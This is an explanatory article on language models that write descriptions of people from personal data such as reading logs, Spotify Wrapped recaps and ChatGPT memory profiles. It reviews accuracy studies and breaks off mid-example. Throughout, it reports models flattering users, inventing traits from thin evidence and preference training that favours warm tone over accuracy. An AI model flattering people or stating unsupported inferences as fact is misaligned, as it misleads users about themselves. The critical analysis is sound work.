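# Language models as portraitists of their users: accuracy, framing and flattery in summaries of personal data

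## What a model-written portrait is, and where people meet one

A model-written portrait is a description of a person that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes from that person's own data. Suppose someone pastes a list of the 240 books they read over the past ten years into a chatbot and asks what kind of person reads these books. The chatbot replies with several paragraphs addressed to "you", about curiosity, a suspicion of easy answers and a taste for unhappy endings. The person mentioned none of these traits, and the chatbot had only titles, authors and a one-line question to work from.

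The list is a *personal collection*, which is a record of items that a person has read, heard, watched, bought, saved or written. A listening history and several years of conversations with a chatbot are also personal collections. The *portrait* is the text a model writes from the collection. A collection represents its owner imperfectly even before a model reads it, because people log books they abandoned, forget to log ones they borrowed, and share accounts. Sharma (2026), in *Your Spotify Wrapped 2026 is now out*, a guide to the music service's latest year-end recap, warns that the recap may not feel very personal to anyone whose toddler used the account all year.

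### Four kinds of sentence

The reply about the 240 books will probably mix four kinds of sentence. The simplest is a *count*: "Forty of your 240 books are histories." An *observation* restates what the record contains, with or without a number: "Most of your histories deal with revolutions and civil wars." An *inference* says something about the person that the record does not contain: "You distrust authority." An *evaluation* judges the person or their taste: "You have an unusually independent mind."

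Anyone with the list can check the count and the observation, though people might disagree about whether a soldier's memoir belongs under history. The list isn't enough to show whether the reader distrusts authority, since they might teach a course on the French Revolution or have a brother who gives them a history book every Christmas. The inference may still be true, but checking it requires asking the reader. The evaluation is even harder to check, because "unusually" compares this reader with others, and the list covers only this one.

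*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes observation from inference in chat logs. In its example, Alice asks a chatbot to help draft an email requesting sick leave from her manager. She has not mentioned her role at work, her relationship with the manager or anything about her health. A model can plausibly guess all three by combining her request with general knowledge of workplaces. The paper describes this as two hops, in which software first extracts the facts the user stated, then derives further attributes from them.

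They also built a tool, the Reflective Layer, that lets users see both hops and trace each inference back to the messages behind it. In one worked example, the observations are that a user wants help with a sick-leave note, woke up with a fever again and can still send some client work that night. The inference, given with 78 per cent confidence, is that she may feel pressure to work while sick. The model generates that figure itself, so it is not a measured success rate. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users then judged 215 inferences that the tool drew from their own histories. They were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted, while others were correct but the user did not want the system to have them.

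Real portraits can contain little observation. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026), a philosophical study of autobiographies written by language models, describes the case of a blogger named Chandler, who asked ChatGPT for a description based on all their chats. The reply portrayed an "eloquent, reflective, intellectually curious" individual. Chandler said the text "sounded like me without being about me". The adjectives combine inference with evaluation, and none of them refers to anything specific that Chandler had written.

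### How the program writes

A language model is a program that continues text. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To answer a question, the program predicts one piece, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Training also gives the model a great deal of general information, including what critics have written about well-known books and what people tend to assume about their readers, so it can start writing about either from a title alone.

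The *prompt* is the text that the model receives. It includes the user's question, the pasted list and usually some instructions from the company running the service. The user does not see these instructions, which may set the tone or rule out certain subjects. The *context window* is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once, counting the prompt, the conversation so far and the reply in progress. Unless the person is well known, nearly everything the model can use about them specifically has to come from text within this limit. Training gives the model general knowledge about people who read Russian novels, but it can learn which ones this person has read only from the prompt. A list of 240 titles fits easily. Ten years of messages may not, in which case the material has to be selected or shortened before the model starts writing.

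Companies train language models further on human preferences because predicting text does not by itself make a program pleasant to talk to. In a common version, people see two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they like better, and the training then makes similar replies more likely. Spotify's *Inside the Archive* describes using a method of this kind on a model that writes listening recaps. People judge the whole reply, so warmth, fluency and confidence count along with correctness. Someone comparing two portraits of a stranger can tell which reads better but has little way to tell which is more accurate. The training can therefore shape a portrait's tone quite directly while doing much less to make its inferences accurate.

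Another language model, called a *model judge*, often checks the results by grading them against written criteria. Companies use one when there is too much text for people to read. The judge might receive the reading list, the portrait and a rule such as "every number in the portrait must match the list", and return a grade with reasons. This can work well for counts and observations. It helps less with a claim such as "You distrust authority", because the judge has no information about the reader beyond the list the writer had. It can check whether the list supports the claim, but not whether the claim is true.

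### Who chooses the data, and who asks the question

In the case of the 240 books, the user does both. ChatGPT, like its main rivals, accepts a pasted list or an uploaded file, and the user can delete the self-help books before sending it. The user also chooses the wording of the request, which can affect the reply more than it may seem. Longo and Kudina mention a user named Smith, who asked ChatGPT to tell her something about herself that she didn't know. Restating her record could hardly satisfy that request, so the wording pushes the reply towards inference. Smith concluded that the program could only "connect dots I had already placed". A user in this position can at least dispute the result. Schwartz, another person in the same study, asked for an image describing his life and had to tell the program that he was a writer and not a photographer.

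Other portraits reach people who didn't ask for them. Spotify Wrapped, whose 2026 edition came out on 2 December, gives each listener a summary of their year, and the company decides which parts of the history to use, what to look for in them and when to publish the result. Some features stay close to the listening history. Listening Receipts shows how the listener spent their listening time, and Top Song Journey gives the number of plays for their top three songs. Sharma describes two that move further from it: Sound Status, which assigns the listener one of six labels for how they engage with music, and Your Year as a Book, which invents a title from the year's themes and genres. Wrapped reaches hundreds of millions of people, so each of the six labels covers tens of millions on average.

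Sharma does not attribute these 2026 features to a language model, and a recap doesn't need one, since a fixed rule can assign a label. But for the 2025 edition, a language model wrote each eligible user a set of short narratives about notable listening days, called the Wrapped Archive. InfoQ's *Inside Spotify's 2025 Wrapped Archive* (2026) describes it as part of a wider shift on digital platforms from plain usage figures to narrative recaps. Listeners can ignore or share such a recap, but they did not choose what it would be about.

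The least visible setting is a *memory profile*, a stored summary of a user that a chatbot adds to later conversations. The current example is ChatGPT's memory. When OpenAI introduced the feature in April 2024, it worked much like a list of notes and relied mostly on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember an upcoming trip. A year later the company added a background process that draws on past chats without waiting for a request. A fuller version followed in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it also revises entries as time passes, so that a trip to Singapore first recorded as planned is later recorded as past.

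The user supplied all the raw material for this kind of portrait, but for other purposes, such as getting a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. The software chooses what to keep, roughly according to what will be useful later. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* notes that the profile now includes the system's inferences as well as facts users stated. The AI had initiated most of the 2,050 memory entries in one study, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026).

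The software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked ChatGPT to print the summary it held about him and published a lightly redacted copy in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, which gives an unusually full look at one such profile. This was before the 2026 redesign, so the format has probably changed, but the summary contains all four kinds of sentence. Its counts include an average message length of 3957.0 and an impossible figure, "User is active 2 days in the last 1 day". It also includes an observation that the user mentioned living in Half Moon Bay, California, and an evaluation that the user "exhibits strong technical expertise". The model inferred from a run of conversations about pelican migration, pelican jokes and imaginary pelicans that the user is "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". Willison agreed that he likes pelicans but said he had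 other interests. He had worried that one silly conversation might weigh too heavily, but after reading the whole summary he found that the model had "quite good taste" in what it made of his history. He objected instead to losing control over what went into each new conversation.

The model itself is the main reader of a memory profile, and the argument for having one is that it improves the model's answers. In OpenAI's demonstration, someone asks which flash equipment to buy for underwater photography. Without memory, the model gives a general checklist; with memory, it names a trigger that fits the user's camera and housing. OpenAI tests whether later replies use the right facts, follow the user's preferences and stay up to date. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the score for taking preferences into account rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent. This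 is good evidence that the profile is useful but little evidence that it describes anyone fairly, because a summary that covered only cameras and hotel rooms could still score well.

Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary does not include everything, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The option "Don't mention this again" makes the topic come up less often but does not delete the source.

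These settings also overlap. Chandler chose the question but left the choice of data to the software. The person with 240 books may be doing the same without realising it. If memory is on, the reply can draw on old conversations as well as the list, and what looks like a shrewd reading of their novels may be something they told the chatbot in an earlier chat. Memory affected Willison's results twice. He asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and got a Half Moon Bay sign in the background. Later he had to restart a test of whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because it already had his location from earlier chats. ChatGPT now offers a temporary chat with an "Unpersonalized" option, which leaves out existing memories. A reader who wants a portrait based only on the list would need something like it.

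Whatever the setting, a portrait can go wrong in three main ways:

- It can make unsupported claims, as when 40 histories become a distrust of authority.
- Its framing can mislead, as when it dwells on the 40 histories and never mentions the 90 detective novels beside them.
- It can flatter, crediting the reader with an unusually independent mind on evidence that would earn almost anyone the same compliment.

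## How a list of items becomes a description of a person

Turning a list of items into a description of a person takes about six steps. A person or a program records the items, selects some of them, adds information such as genre, and states the task in a prompt. The model then generates the text, and sometimes a person or another program checks it. The steps before generation determine much of what the model can write.

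Another invented reader, again with 240 books from ten years, makes the losses easy to count:

| Kind of book | Books | Share of the list | Average number in a random sample of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | 96 | 40% | 6 |
| History | 48 | 20% | 3 |
| Fantasy, read aloud to a child | 36 | 15% | 2.25 |
| Self-help | 24 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Classics, half of them unfinished | 24 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Poetry | 12 | 5% | 0.75 |

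### What the log leaves out

A typical reading log records each book's title, author and a date. One reader's log lists 36 fantasy novels and 24 classics. The reader read the fantasy novels to a child at bedtime and put 12 of the classics back on the shelf half read, but the log doesn't record either fact. A model summarizing the log may well describe an adult who escapes into imaginary worlds and has worked through the canon.

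The missing facts change the numbers too. Without the child's books and the abandoned classics, 192 books remain. Crime rises from two-fifths of the list to half, and classics fall from a tenth to a sixteenth. The shares in the table accurately describe everything the reader opened, but not what they chose for themselves and finished. The log also has one line for each book, whether it's a book of poems the reader has opened every week for years or a thriller they finished on a flight.

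Music services record far more, since the app can log every play, but they still have to decide what counts. To get a personalised Wrapped in 2025, a listener had to play at least 30 songs for more than 30 seconds each and listen to at least five artists, according to Spotify. Plays in private mode did not count towards that minimum, nor did songs or playlists the listener had excluded from their taste profile. Spotify also stops counting before the year ends. It told critics that waiting until 31 December would delay the release by several months, according to The Express Tribune. Some users adjust their digital footprints to make the recap look better, according to InfoQ.

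### Which items reach the model

All 240 titles fit easily in a prompt, but a company writing portraits for millions of people has a reason to send fewer, because longer prompts cost more to process. Suppose an app sends a random 15. The chance that the sample contains no poetry is the chance that the first book isn't poetry, times the chance that the second isn't either, and so on through all 15:

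(228/240) × (227/239) × … × (214/226) ≈ 0.45

So about 45 per cent of samples contain no evidence that this person reads poetry. Another 38 per cent contain exactly one poetry book, which could easily have been a present. Only about one sample in six has two or more. The app would have to send 52 books to bring the chance of including no poetry below 5 per cent.

The errors in a random sample at least vary from run to run. Someone who gets five portraits from five samples will probably see poetry in some of them and can suspect that the others missed something. Selecting the "most frequent" items removes that clue. If the app keeps only the three largest genres, it sends crime, history and fantasy on every run and drops the other 60 books, a quarter of the list. The five portraits will then be consistent about what this person reads, and a reader could easily mistake that consistency for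 accuracy. The selection also presents the child's bedtime books as one of the adult's three main interests.

Ranking by author has much the same effect. Crime writers often produce long series, so if the 12 poetry books are by 12 different poets, a list of top authors will probably contain no poets. Spotify applied a comparable threshold to albums in the 2025 Wrapped, counting an album only if the listener had played at least 70 per cent of its tracks. Someone who played one song from each of 200 long albums would have had no top albums. Spotify acknowledges that there are "many valid ways to rank listening habits", and each of them leaves some habits out.

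An app can avoid leaving out minor interests by taking at least one book from every genre. The prompt then has to include each genre's share of the full list, or the model may treat two poetry books out of 15 as a sign that poetry is a major interest.

When a collection is too long for one prompt, a common solution is to summarise it in batches and then summarise the summaries. A less obvious drawback of this method is that it favours a short craze over a steady minor interest. Suppose an app summarised the reading list one year at a time. Each batch has about 24 books, of which one or two are poetry, and a sensible summary might leave those out. If all ten yearly summaries do so, the final portrait contains no poetry, even though the reader kept up the habit for a decade. If the same 12 poetry books had all fallen in one year, they would have made up half of that batch, and almost any summary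 would have mentioned them.

### Labels, and what the model adds from its training

A list of titles doesn't include genres, so Spotify tags each track in its catalogue with the genres it considers relevant, then scores each genre by how often the listener played tracks with that tag. A listener's top genre therefore depends on both what they played and how Spotify tagged it. In 2024 some of the labels became a running joke. ifanr's *你的音乐年度报告，怎么越来越有 AI 味了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site on why music recaps increasingly feel machine-made, cites "Pink Pilates Princess Strut Pop" and suggests that even people who play such songs probably wouldn't use the phrase to describe their taste to a friend.

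Books are no easier to sort. Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* is a classic, but many people read it as self-help. The invented reader has 24 books in each of those groups, and moving six borderline titles from classics to self-help would leave 18 classics and 30 self-help books. A portrait could then describe the reader as preferring practical advice to literature, only because of how those six books were classified.

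If the user pastes only titles, the model has to identify the books from its general knowledge, usually without showing which books it settled on. It can pick the wrong one. *The Outsider* is the usual British title of a 1942 novel by Albert Camus, but it is also the title of a 1956 study of alienation by Colin Wilson and a 2018 novel by Stephen King that begins as a murder investigation. Without an author column, the model has to guess, perhaps from the titles nearby. If it guesses Camus when the user was reading King, it may wrongly mention existentialism in its description of the user.

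The same general knowledge also makes these portraits interesting. It lets a model find that a third of the histories are about states that collapsed, or that nearly all the crime novels are set in small towns. A program without this knowledge could count authors but could not find these links, which no column records and the reader may never have noticed.

However, information about a book doesn't show how someone read it. A model could discuss the ending of *Middlemarch* with a reader who gave up on page 90, and even praise their patience, because the log doesn't show that they stopped. The training text also contains an enormous amount about *Middlemarch* and perhaps nothing about a pamphlet by a small-press poet, so the model can write something specific about the novel but has to rely on the pamphlet's title or make something up. Famous books will probably take up more of the portrait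 than their share of the reading, which is another way the 12 poetry books could be left out.

### Stating the task and counting the books

The wording of the request also matters, since a request for three surprising insights will usually produce three, whether or not the list contains any. The prompt is also the easiest place to add facts the log left out, with a sentence such as "The fantasy was for my daughter and I gave up on half the classics".

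Counting is also better done by ordinary code. A language model produces a number in the same way as any other word, by predicting it from the text so far. It can do this without going through all 240 titles, deciding which ones are crime novels and keeping a running total. The sentence "About a hundred of your books are crime novels" might come from a careful tally or from a general impression of the list. The best current models can count a list of this size correctly if they work through it item by item or write a short program, but the finished paragraph doesn't show whether they did. Ordinary code that counts the entries labelled "crime" returns 96 every time, and anyone can inspect it.

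The code's counts are only as accurate as the labels. If a model labels the titles and gets 95 per cent of them right, 12 of the 240 are wrong, which is as many books as the reader has in poetry. It is safer for the model to propose a genre for each title in a table, for the reader to correct the table, and for code to do the counting. The totals then go into the prompt, and the model only has to write about them.

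### Chance, order and length

The model writes its reply one piece at a time, and chat services usually choose each piece partly at random, so two portraits from the same list can differ by chance alone. An early choice can also shape what follows, because the model continues from its own text. If the first sentence calls the reader "drawn to dark places", the following sentences will probably present the crime novels, the histories of war and even the poetry as further signs of this. Another run might open by calling the reader curious and use the same books to support that.

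The order of the list could affect the portrait. An export sorted by newest first starts with whatever the reader finished last month, while one sorted alphabetically by genre starts with the classics, half of which this reader abandoned. In experiments, earlier language models used a fact in a long input more reliably when it appeared near the beginning or the end than in the middle, and summaries of long texts can be similarly uneven. Those experiments did not use reading lists, and models have improved since, so it's uncertain how much the order of 240 titles affects a portrait today.

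A model's portrait of a reader is usually a few paragraphs long, however long the list of books is. If it names ten titles, it leaves out ten from a list of 20 and 230 from a list of 240. The longer the list, the more the portrait depends on which books the model picks as examples.

A user can check whether chance or the order of the list affects the portrait by repeating the request several times, each time shuffling the list and starting a new chat with memory off. If a claim appears in only one of five portraits, it probably reflects chance or order more than the books. A claim that appears in all five could still be wrong, because the log omits the same facts every time.

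### Spotify's Wrapped Archive

When a description is made from a pasted list, the reader usually has to check it. A company that publishes portraits to hundreds of millions of people needs a more systematic way of checking. Spotify's Wrapped Archive is an unusually well-documented example because its engineers described the whole process. In FOX 21's *It's time to unpack Spotify Wrapped*, Marc Hazan, a senior marketing executive at Spotify, called the Archive the most AI-focused part of Wrapped 2025.

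Code did the selecting. Spotify wrote a set of rules, in order of priority, to find up to five "remarkable days" in each listener's year. Several of the rules simply look for a maximum:

- the day with the most minutes of music, or of podcasts
- the day with the most artists the listener had never played before
- the day they spent longest with one favourite artist
- the day when one genre dominated

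Other rules identify a burst of older music or the day furthest from the listener's usual taste. The listener's birthday and New Year's Day were also candidates. The software ranked the candidates by "narrative potential and statistical strength". Five days are less than 1.5 per cent of a year, and the rules favour exceptional days. Someone who plays quiet piano music all year and heavy metal on one Saturday could get a story about the Saturday. That story would suit a feature about memorable days, but it would be a poor basis for describing the person's taste.

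The prompt had two layers. One was a *system prompt*, the same for everyone, which required the model to base every insight on actual listening behaviour. It asked for a tone that was "witty, sincere, and quietly playful" and ruled out references to drugs, alcohol, sex and violence. That last rule is reasonable for a mass audience, but it means that a report on an evening of drinking songs has to focus on something other than drinking.

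The second layer, the *user prompt*, contained the material for one day, including the detailed listening log, the listener's overall Wrapped data, their country (for spelling and vocabulary) and any reports the model had already written for them, so that it would not repeat itself. It also included ready-made statistics because, in the engineers' words, "LLMs are bad at math". The model also received the day's category. If the rules had picked a date as the Most Nostalgic Day, the model only had to write a story on that theme, not decide whether the listening was nostalgic.

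Spotify's staff worked on these prompts daily for more than three months, comparing versions and combining grades from model judges with human review. They found that adding more instructions made the writing less creative. Adding rules to make portraits more accurate may therefore remove some of the liveliness that makes people want to read them.

The best available models were too expensive to run more than a billion times, so the engineers trained a small model to imitate a large one, a method called *distillation*. The large model wrote sample reports, staff selected and reviewed the best, and the small model learned from those. The engineers then tuned the small model on human preferences using *direct preference optimisation*. Spotify says it reached "strong preference parity" with the original, which means people liked its reports about as much, not that the reports were as accurate.

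The small model then wrote about 1.4 billion reports for roughly 350 million listeners in four days. That was too many for people to review, so larger models graded a random sample of about 165,000 reports, or one in every 8,500, for accuracy, safety, tone and formatting. The engineers got more consistent grades by asking several small questions about each report instead of one big one, and by making the grading model write out its reasons before giving a score.

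A sample of this size is good at finding common faults. If one report in a thousand had a defect, the sample would contain about 165 of them, and the engineers could search the full set for similar wording and delete the affected reports in bulk. A rarer defect, found in one report per million, would affect about 1,400 reports, but there is an 85 per cent chance that the sample would contain none of them. Outsiders know how the checking worked, but they do not know how accurate the reports were because Spotify has not published the share that failed.

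The checking caught an error in some reports on a listener's Biggest Discovery Day, which gave the wrong number of newly discovered artists. The rule for choosing the day was correct, but a time-zone bug earlier in the process sometimes caused the software to pick the wrong date. Spotify doesn't explain the bug in detail, but a program that mixes two time zones can move a late session to another day. When it is 11.30 at night in São Paulo, for example, it is already 2.30 the next morning in London in winter. The model received a false figure and, as the engineers put it, "faithfully wrote a compelling story about it". The engineers traced the error through the report records, fixed the bug, deleted the affected reports and generated new ones.

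In this case, the model had followed its instructions and every statement came from the data it received, but the data was wrong. A judge checking the report against the same false figure would have passed it, so finding this kind of error requires going back to the original log. The 240-book reader could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a reading app recorded 60 old books under the date the user imported them, a model might write a fluent but false story about the week the user fell in love with reading.

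Listeners also add something that the data doesn't contain. Spotify mentions a Biggest Music Listening Day that turned out to be the listener's wedding day. Lozo (2025), in *Spotify users lamented Wrapped in 2024*, jokes that the Archive can remind you of the sad song you played 100 times after someone dumped you on 14 February. The listener remembers the break-up, although the log holds only the song, the date and the 100 plays. This is arguably the best case for staying close to the record, because a date and a title can be enough to evoke something personal, with no risk of an invented explanation. ifanr points out that the Chinese service NetEase Cloud Music was already working this way in 2018, using simple rules and fixed templates to show people the song they had most often played on repeat or the ones they had listened to late at night. ifanr also cites a 2007 experiment by Petr Janata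 and colleagues in which, on average, about 30 per cent of the songs played brought back a memory from the participant's own life.

### What is known about Wrapped 2026

The 2026 edition appears to have dropped this kind of writing. ifanr, citing the business magazine Fast Company, reports that Spotify removed the AI-driven data stories and returned the emphasis to detailed figures and interactive features. Much of the visible material was made by people. The artist Karan Singh illustrated Sound Status, whose six labels describe listening habits as relationship statuses such as "single" or "open relationship". A Spotify team filmed 25 real locations for a feature called Listening Place.

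It is less clear whether any text in the new edition comes from a language model. The most likely candidate is Your Year as a Book, because Sharma describes each listener's title as unique. Nobody could write that many titles by hand. A model could have written them, or software could have assembled them from phrases written by people, and Spotify doesn't appear to have said which. The Express Tribune reported that Spotify, responding to earlier rumours, said human teams produce Wrapped's design and copy and AI has a limited role in interpreting listening data. That may be true of Wrapped as a whole, but a model wrote the text that listeners read in the Archive.

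Even with this change, there is only weak evidence that listeners dislike model-written portraits. The 2024 edition of Wrapped included an AI-generated podcast in which two synthetic hosts discussed the listener's year, sometimes praising their taste and sometimes misreading their habits. According to ifanr, the number of participants grew by only 10 per cent that year, the slowest growth in five years, and growth recovered to 20 per cent in 2025. But the 2024 edition had also left out the popular genre rankings. The 2025 edition restored them and added albums, play counts and a group game, as Lozo notes, and it also included 1.4 billion model-written reports.

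## Four meanings of accuracy, and whether people recognise themselves

The number of people who open a year-end recap is weak evidence that the recap describes them accurately. A better test would look at the descriptions themselves, but "accurate" can refer to at least four standards, and a portrait can meet one of them while failing another:

- *Fidelity to the record* means that the data supports every claim in the portrait.
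- *Coverage of the record* means that the portrait reflects the main contents of the data in roughly the right proportions.
- *Truth about the person* means that the claims match what the person is like, whether or not the data contains any sign of it.
- *Self-recognition* means that the person says the portrait fits them.

Researchers can check fidelity and coverage using the data alone, but to check truth they need outside evidence, such as an interview or a record of the person's later choices. They can measure self-recognition by asking people whether they recognise themselves in the portrait, but the answers show how people reacted to it, and people can be wrong about themselves.

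Statements about the reader with 240 books can meet some of these standards and fail others. "Fantasy is one of your three main genres" is faithful to the log but misleading, because the fantasy books were the child's bedtime reading. "You give up on difficult books" may be true of someone who abandoned 12 classics, but nothing in the log supports it, and the reader might deny it. "You read more crime than anything else" is faithful and true, and the reader would probably agree, but as a complete portrait it would leave out 60 per cent of the list. "You like a good story, but you also want to learn something" would please almost anyone, including this reader, and a model could write it without seeing the list.

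### Hard cases

Some collections make the standards conflict however carefully a model reads them.

| Case | Sentence that fits the record | What the person could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared account | "You played 300 nursery rhymes this year." | A toddler had the tablet. |
| Gifts | "Nine of your books are about the Second World War." | A father-in-law chose all nine. |
| Books owned but unread | "You own all seven volumes of Proust." | The bookmark is on page 40 of the first. |
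| Reading for work | "You read 30 books on tax law." | The reader is a tax lawyer who relaxes with comics. |
| Music played for sleep | "Rain sounds are your most-played genre." | Nobody is awake to hear most of them. |
| A favourite genre rarely streamed | "You played samba three times." | The listener dances to a live samba band every Friday. |

Most of these sentences are true as worded, and the one about nursery rhymes would be true if it said "this account played". Problems arise when a model replaces "own" or "played" with "love", because a log of what someone did seldom includes why they did it.

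Music for sleep also makes coverage hard to define. Someone who plays rain sounds for eight hours a night and other music for two hours a day spends 80 per cent of their listening time on rain. A portrait that gave rain 80 per cent of its space would cover the listening history well, but the listener would find it absurd.

However well it is worded, a portrait of the samba dancer could be faithful to every track in their listening history and still miss the music they care about most, unless they mention it.

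### Profiles in words instead of numbers

Most attempts to measure this come from research on recommender systems, which pick the next song, film or video for a user. Such a system usually represents each person as a long list of numbers that the person can't read or correct. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed using a short text instead. One program would summarise the person's preferences from their ratings or history, within a length limit. The person would fix any mistakes, and another program would then choose recommendations using only the corrected text. Ideally, the text would describe people's interests as they would themselves, or at least in a way they agreed with when they saw it.

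An invented example in the paper shows why fidelity can't establish what a person likes. Someone has rated nine films and disliked *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. According to the first summary, they dislike romantic comedies, films about the Second World War and complicated films. The person replies that they dislike drunken antics and most violence, unless the cinematography is great, and that they enjoy a more refined romantic comedy. Both descriptions roughly fit the nine ratings.

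A person's own account can mislead too, because what people say they prefer can differ from what they choose, as Radlinski and colleagues point out. Someone may ask for documentaries and watch reality television every night. "You mostly watch reality television" and "You want to watch more documentaries" can both be true of them, but their viewing history supports only the first. If they reject that description, their objection doesn't show that it is false. A log can record habits that a person has forgotten or would rather not mention, which is a good reason to base portraits on data.

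The paper also asked whether it is better to describe some of a person's interests perfectly or all of them less well, and left the question open. Later systems often made this choice unintentionally. Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, had language models write profiles from people's reviews. The average rating was 4 out of 5, so the vast majority of profiles contained only positive preferences, and they missed anything that reviewers seldom mention. Such a profile can be faithful and true without revealing that the person can't stand horror films. Researchers did not always check for such gaps in early evaluations. *SciNUP* (2025), a study of profiles for recommending scientific papers, mentions a user study that assessed text profiles for fluency, informativeness, conciseness and relevance, but a profile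 could do well on all four and still be wrong about the person.

### Fidelity competes with coverage

In *GISTBench*, Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) measured fidelity and coverage separately. They gave 11 language models people's histories with videos, books or music and asked for each person's interests, along with the items that supported them. An interest passed if the history contained enough evidence, such as two likes or three videos watched at length, and not too many skips or dislikes. The fidelity score is roughly the share of a model's interest categories that passed. The coverage score compares the number that passed with the number of categories for which at least one model had found enough evidence.

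On a dataset assembled from real short-video histories, DeepSeek-R1 scored 82.4 per cent for fidelity but only 43.9 per cent for coverage. GPT-5 scored 67.8 and 53.5 per cent. Every model did better on fidelity than on coverage on this dataset and a second video dataset, so omission was the bigger problem. Unsupported interests were still common. Claude 4.6, for example, scored only 50 per cent for fidelity on the first dataset. But an interest could be counted as unsupported for a minor reason, such as having two long views behind it when the rule required three.

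The models also found different interests. In a follow-up with seven of them, Fostiropoulos and colleagues counted every interest that at least one model had supported with enough evidence. Only 1.3 per cent of these interests were found by all seven models, and 41.4 per cent were found by just one. Someone who asks two models for a portrait will therefore probably get two partly different sets of interests, both supported by evidence.

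The same team also tested how well interests backed by evidence match the ones people claim, by comparing the models' answers with what 593 users had reported about themselves. DeepSeek-R1 again matched best, and 62.3 per cent of the interests it listed were among those the users had named. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, because people forget interests when they fill in a survey. Stronger models have since replaced those in the test, so the exact scores are probably out of date.

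A company can raise fidelity by requiring more evidence for each inference, but this reduces coverage. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that lets Instagram users see and edit the interests it has inferred about them. When the team required three supporting events for each interest instead of none, the share of interests that matched a reference profile rose from 69.9 to 77.4 per cent, while the share of the reference profile that was retained fell from 46.2 to 28.7 per cent. A language model wrote the reference profile, so neither figure measures whether the interests are true of the person. The three-event rule also removes any interest with only two events behind it, whether it was a whim or the start of a new passion.

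### The Deezer study

None of these scores measures how people react to a whole paragraph about themselves. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues tested this at the music streaming service Deezer for *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025). Sixty-four employees aged 22 to 48 volunteered and took part during paid working hours over three days in April 2025.

The researchers took four overlapping windows from each person's listening history, covering the last 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. From each window they selected 15 tracks, choosing the most-played artists and then those artists' most-played tracks, so that one album on repeat would not fill the list. Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each received the titles, play counts, artists, albums, release dates, countries and genres, and wrote a one-paragraph description for each window. This produced 12 portraits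 of each person.

Each participant read their own 12 portraits mixed in random order with five portraits of other people, and rated how well each matched their musical taste, from 1 for "not at all" to 7 for "very much". The researchers then calculated a score for each of the person's own portraits:

score = rating of own portrait − median rating of the five strangers' portraits

Suppose someone gives their own portrait a 6 and the strangers' portraits 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The strangers' median is 3, so the score is 6 minus 3, which is 3. A more generous rater might give their own portrait a 6 but the strangers' portraits 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6. The median is then 5 and the score is 1. The subtraction corrects for generosity and for vagueness, since a description that suits everybody earns about the same rating from a stranger as from its subject. It doesn't correct for clues such as the names of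 artists, which some portraits included. A participant who spotted a favourite band could guess that the portrait was theirs before rating the rest.

People rated their own portraits above the strangers' portraits. Ratings also differed between models (p = 0.006). Llama's portraits scored highest, although the margins of error overlapped. The length of the listening window made no clear difference (p = 0.19). A month's top 15 tracks seem to have been enough for most people to recognise themselves.

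Since all three models worked from the same tracks, Llama's lead may have come from its style. Its portraits were the longest, averaging 638 characters, compared with 543 for DeepSeek's and 396 for Gemini's. They also often named artists and tracks, which some participants liked, although the prompt included an instruction not to focus on names.

The published test's degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of ratings, correspond to 1,088 ratings, or 64 people times all 17 portraits. But people gave only 768 ratings to portraits of themselves. If the comparison between models did include portraits of strangers, the p-values don't measure quite what they appear to. The test also apparently treats 12 ratings from one person as if they came from 12 people, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

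### Who got better portraits

Specialists, who listen to a narrow range of music, gave their portraits higher scores than generalists did. Sguerra and colleagues suggest that 15 tracks can represent a narrow taste well but may be too few for a broad one. Older participants and people who listened to older songs also gave higher scores. Women gave slightly lower scores than men. A preference for popular music made no reliable difference to the scores.

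Genre mattered too, but a simple comparison could mislead. Portraits full of metal, for example, may score well because metal fans tend to be specialists, who are easier to describe. The researchers therefore used a *doubly robust* estimate, which combines two statistical models and is sound if either one is right. One model predicts the score from the listener's age, range and usual genres, and the other predicts how likely that listener was to have a lot of metal among the 15 tracks.

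After this adjustment, a larger share of rap still lowered the scores for all three language models, and a larger share of metal still raised them. The study doesn't show whether this was caused by poor genre labels or by the way the models write about rap. The results for any one genre are also uncertain, because a genre was included if it appeared in the histories of at least a fifth of the participants, which could mean as few as 13 people. If the rap result holds up in a larger group, though, rap fans would regularly get worse portraits than metal fans from the same software.

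### One list, three portraits

The paper prints one participant's list from the 90-day window, which has 15 tracks and 98 plays in total. The most played track is "This is a Mood" by the British act Franc Moody, with 19 plays. Six songs by artists from Latin America and Spain have 44 plays combined. "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)" has eight plays and no artist or genre. That track, "Big Zen" and two tracks named after a frequency of 396 hertz account for 19 plays, almost a fifth of the total.

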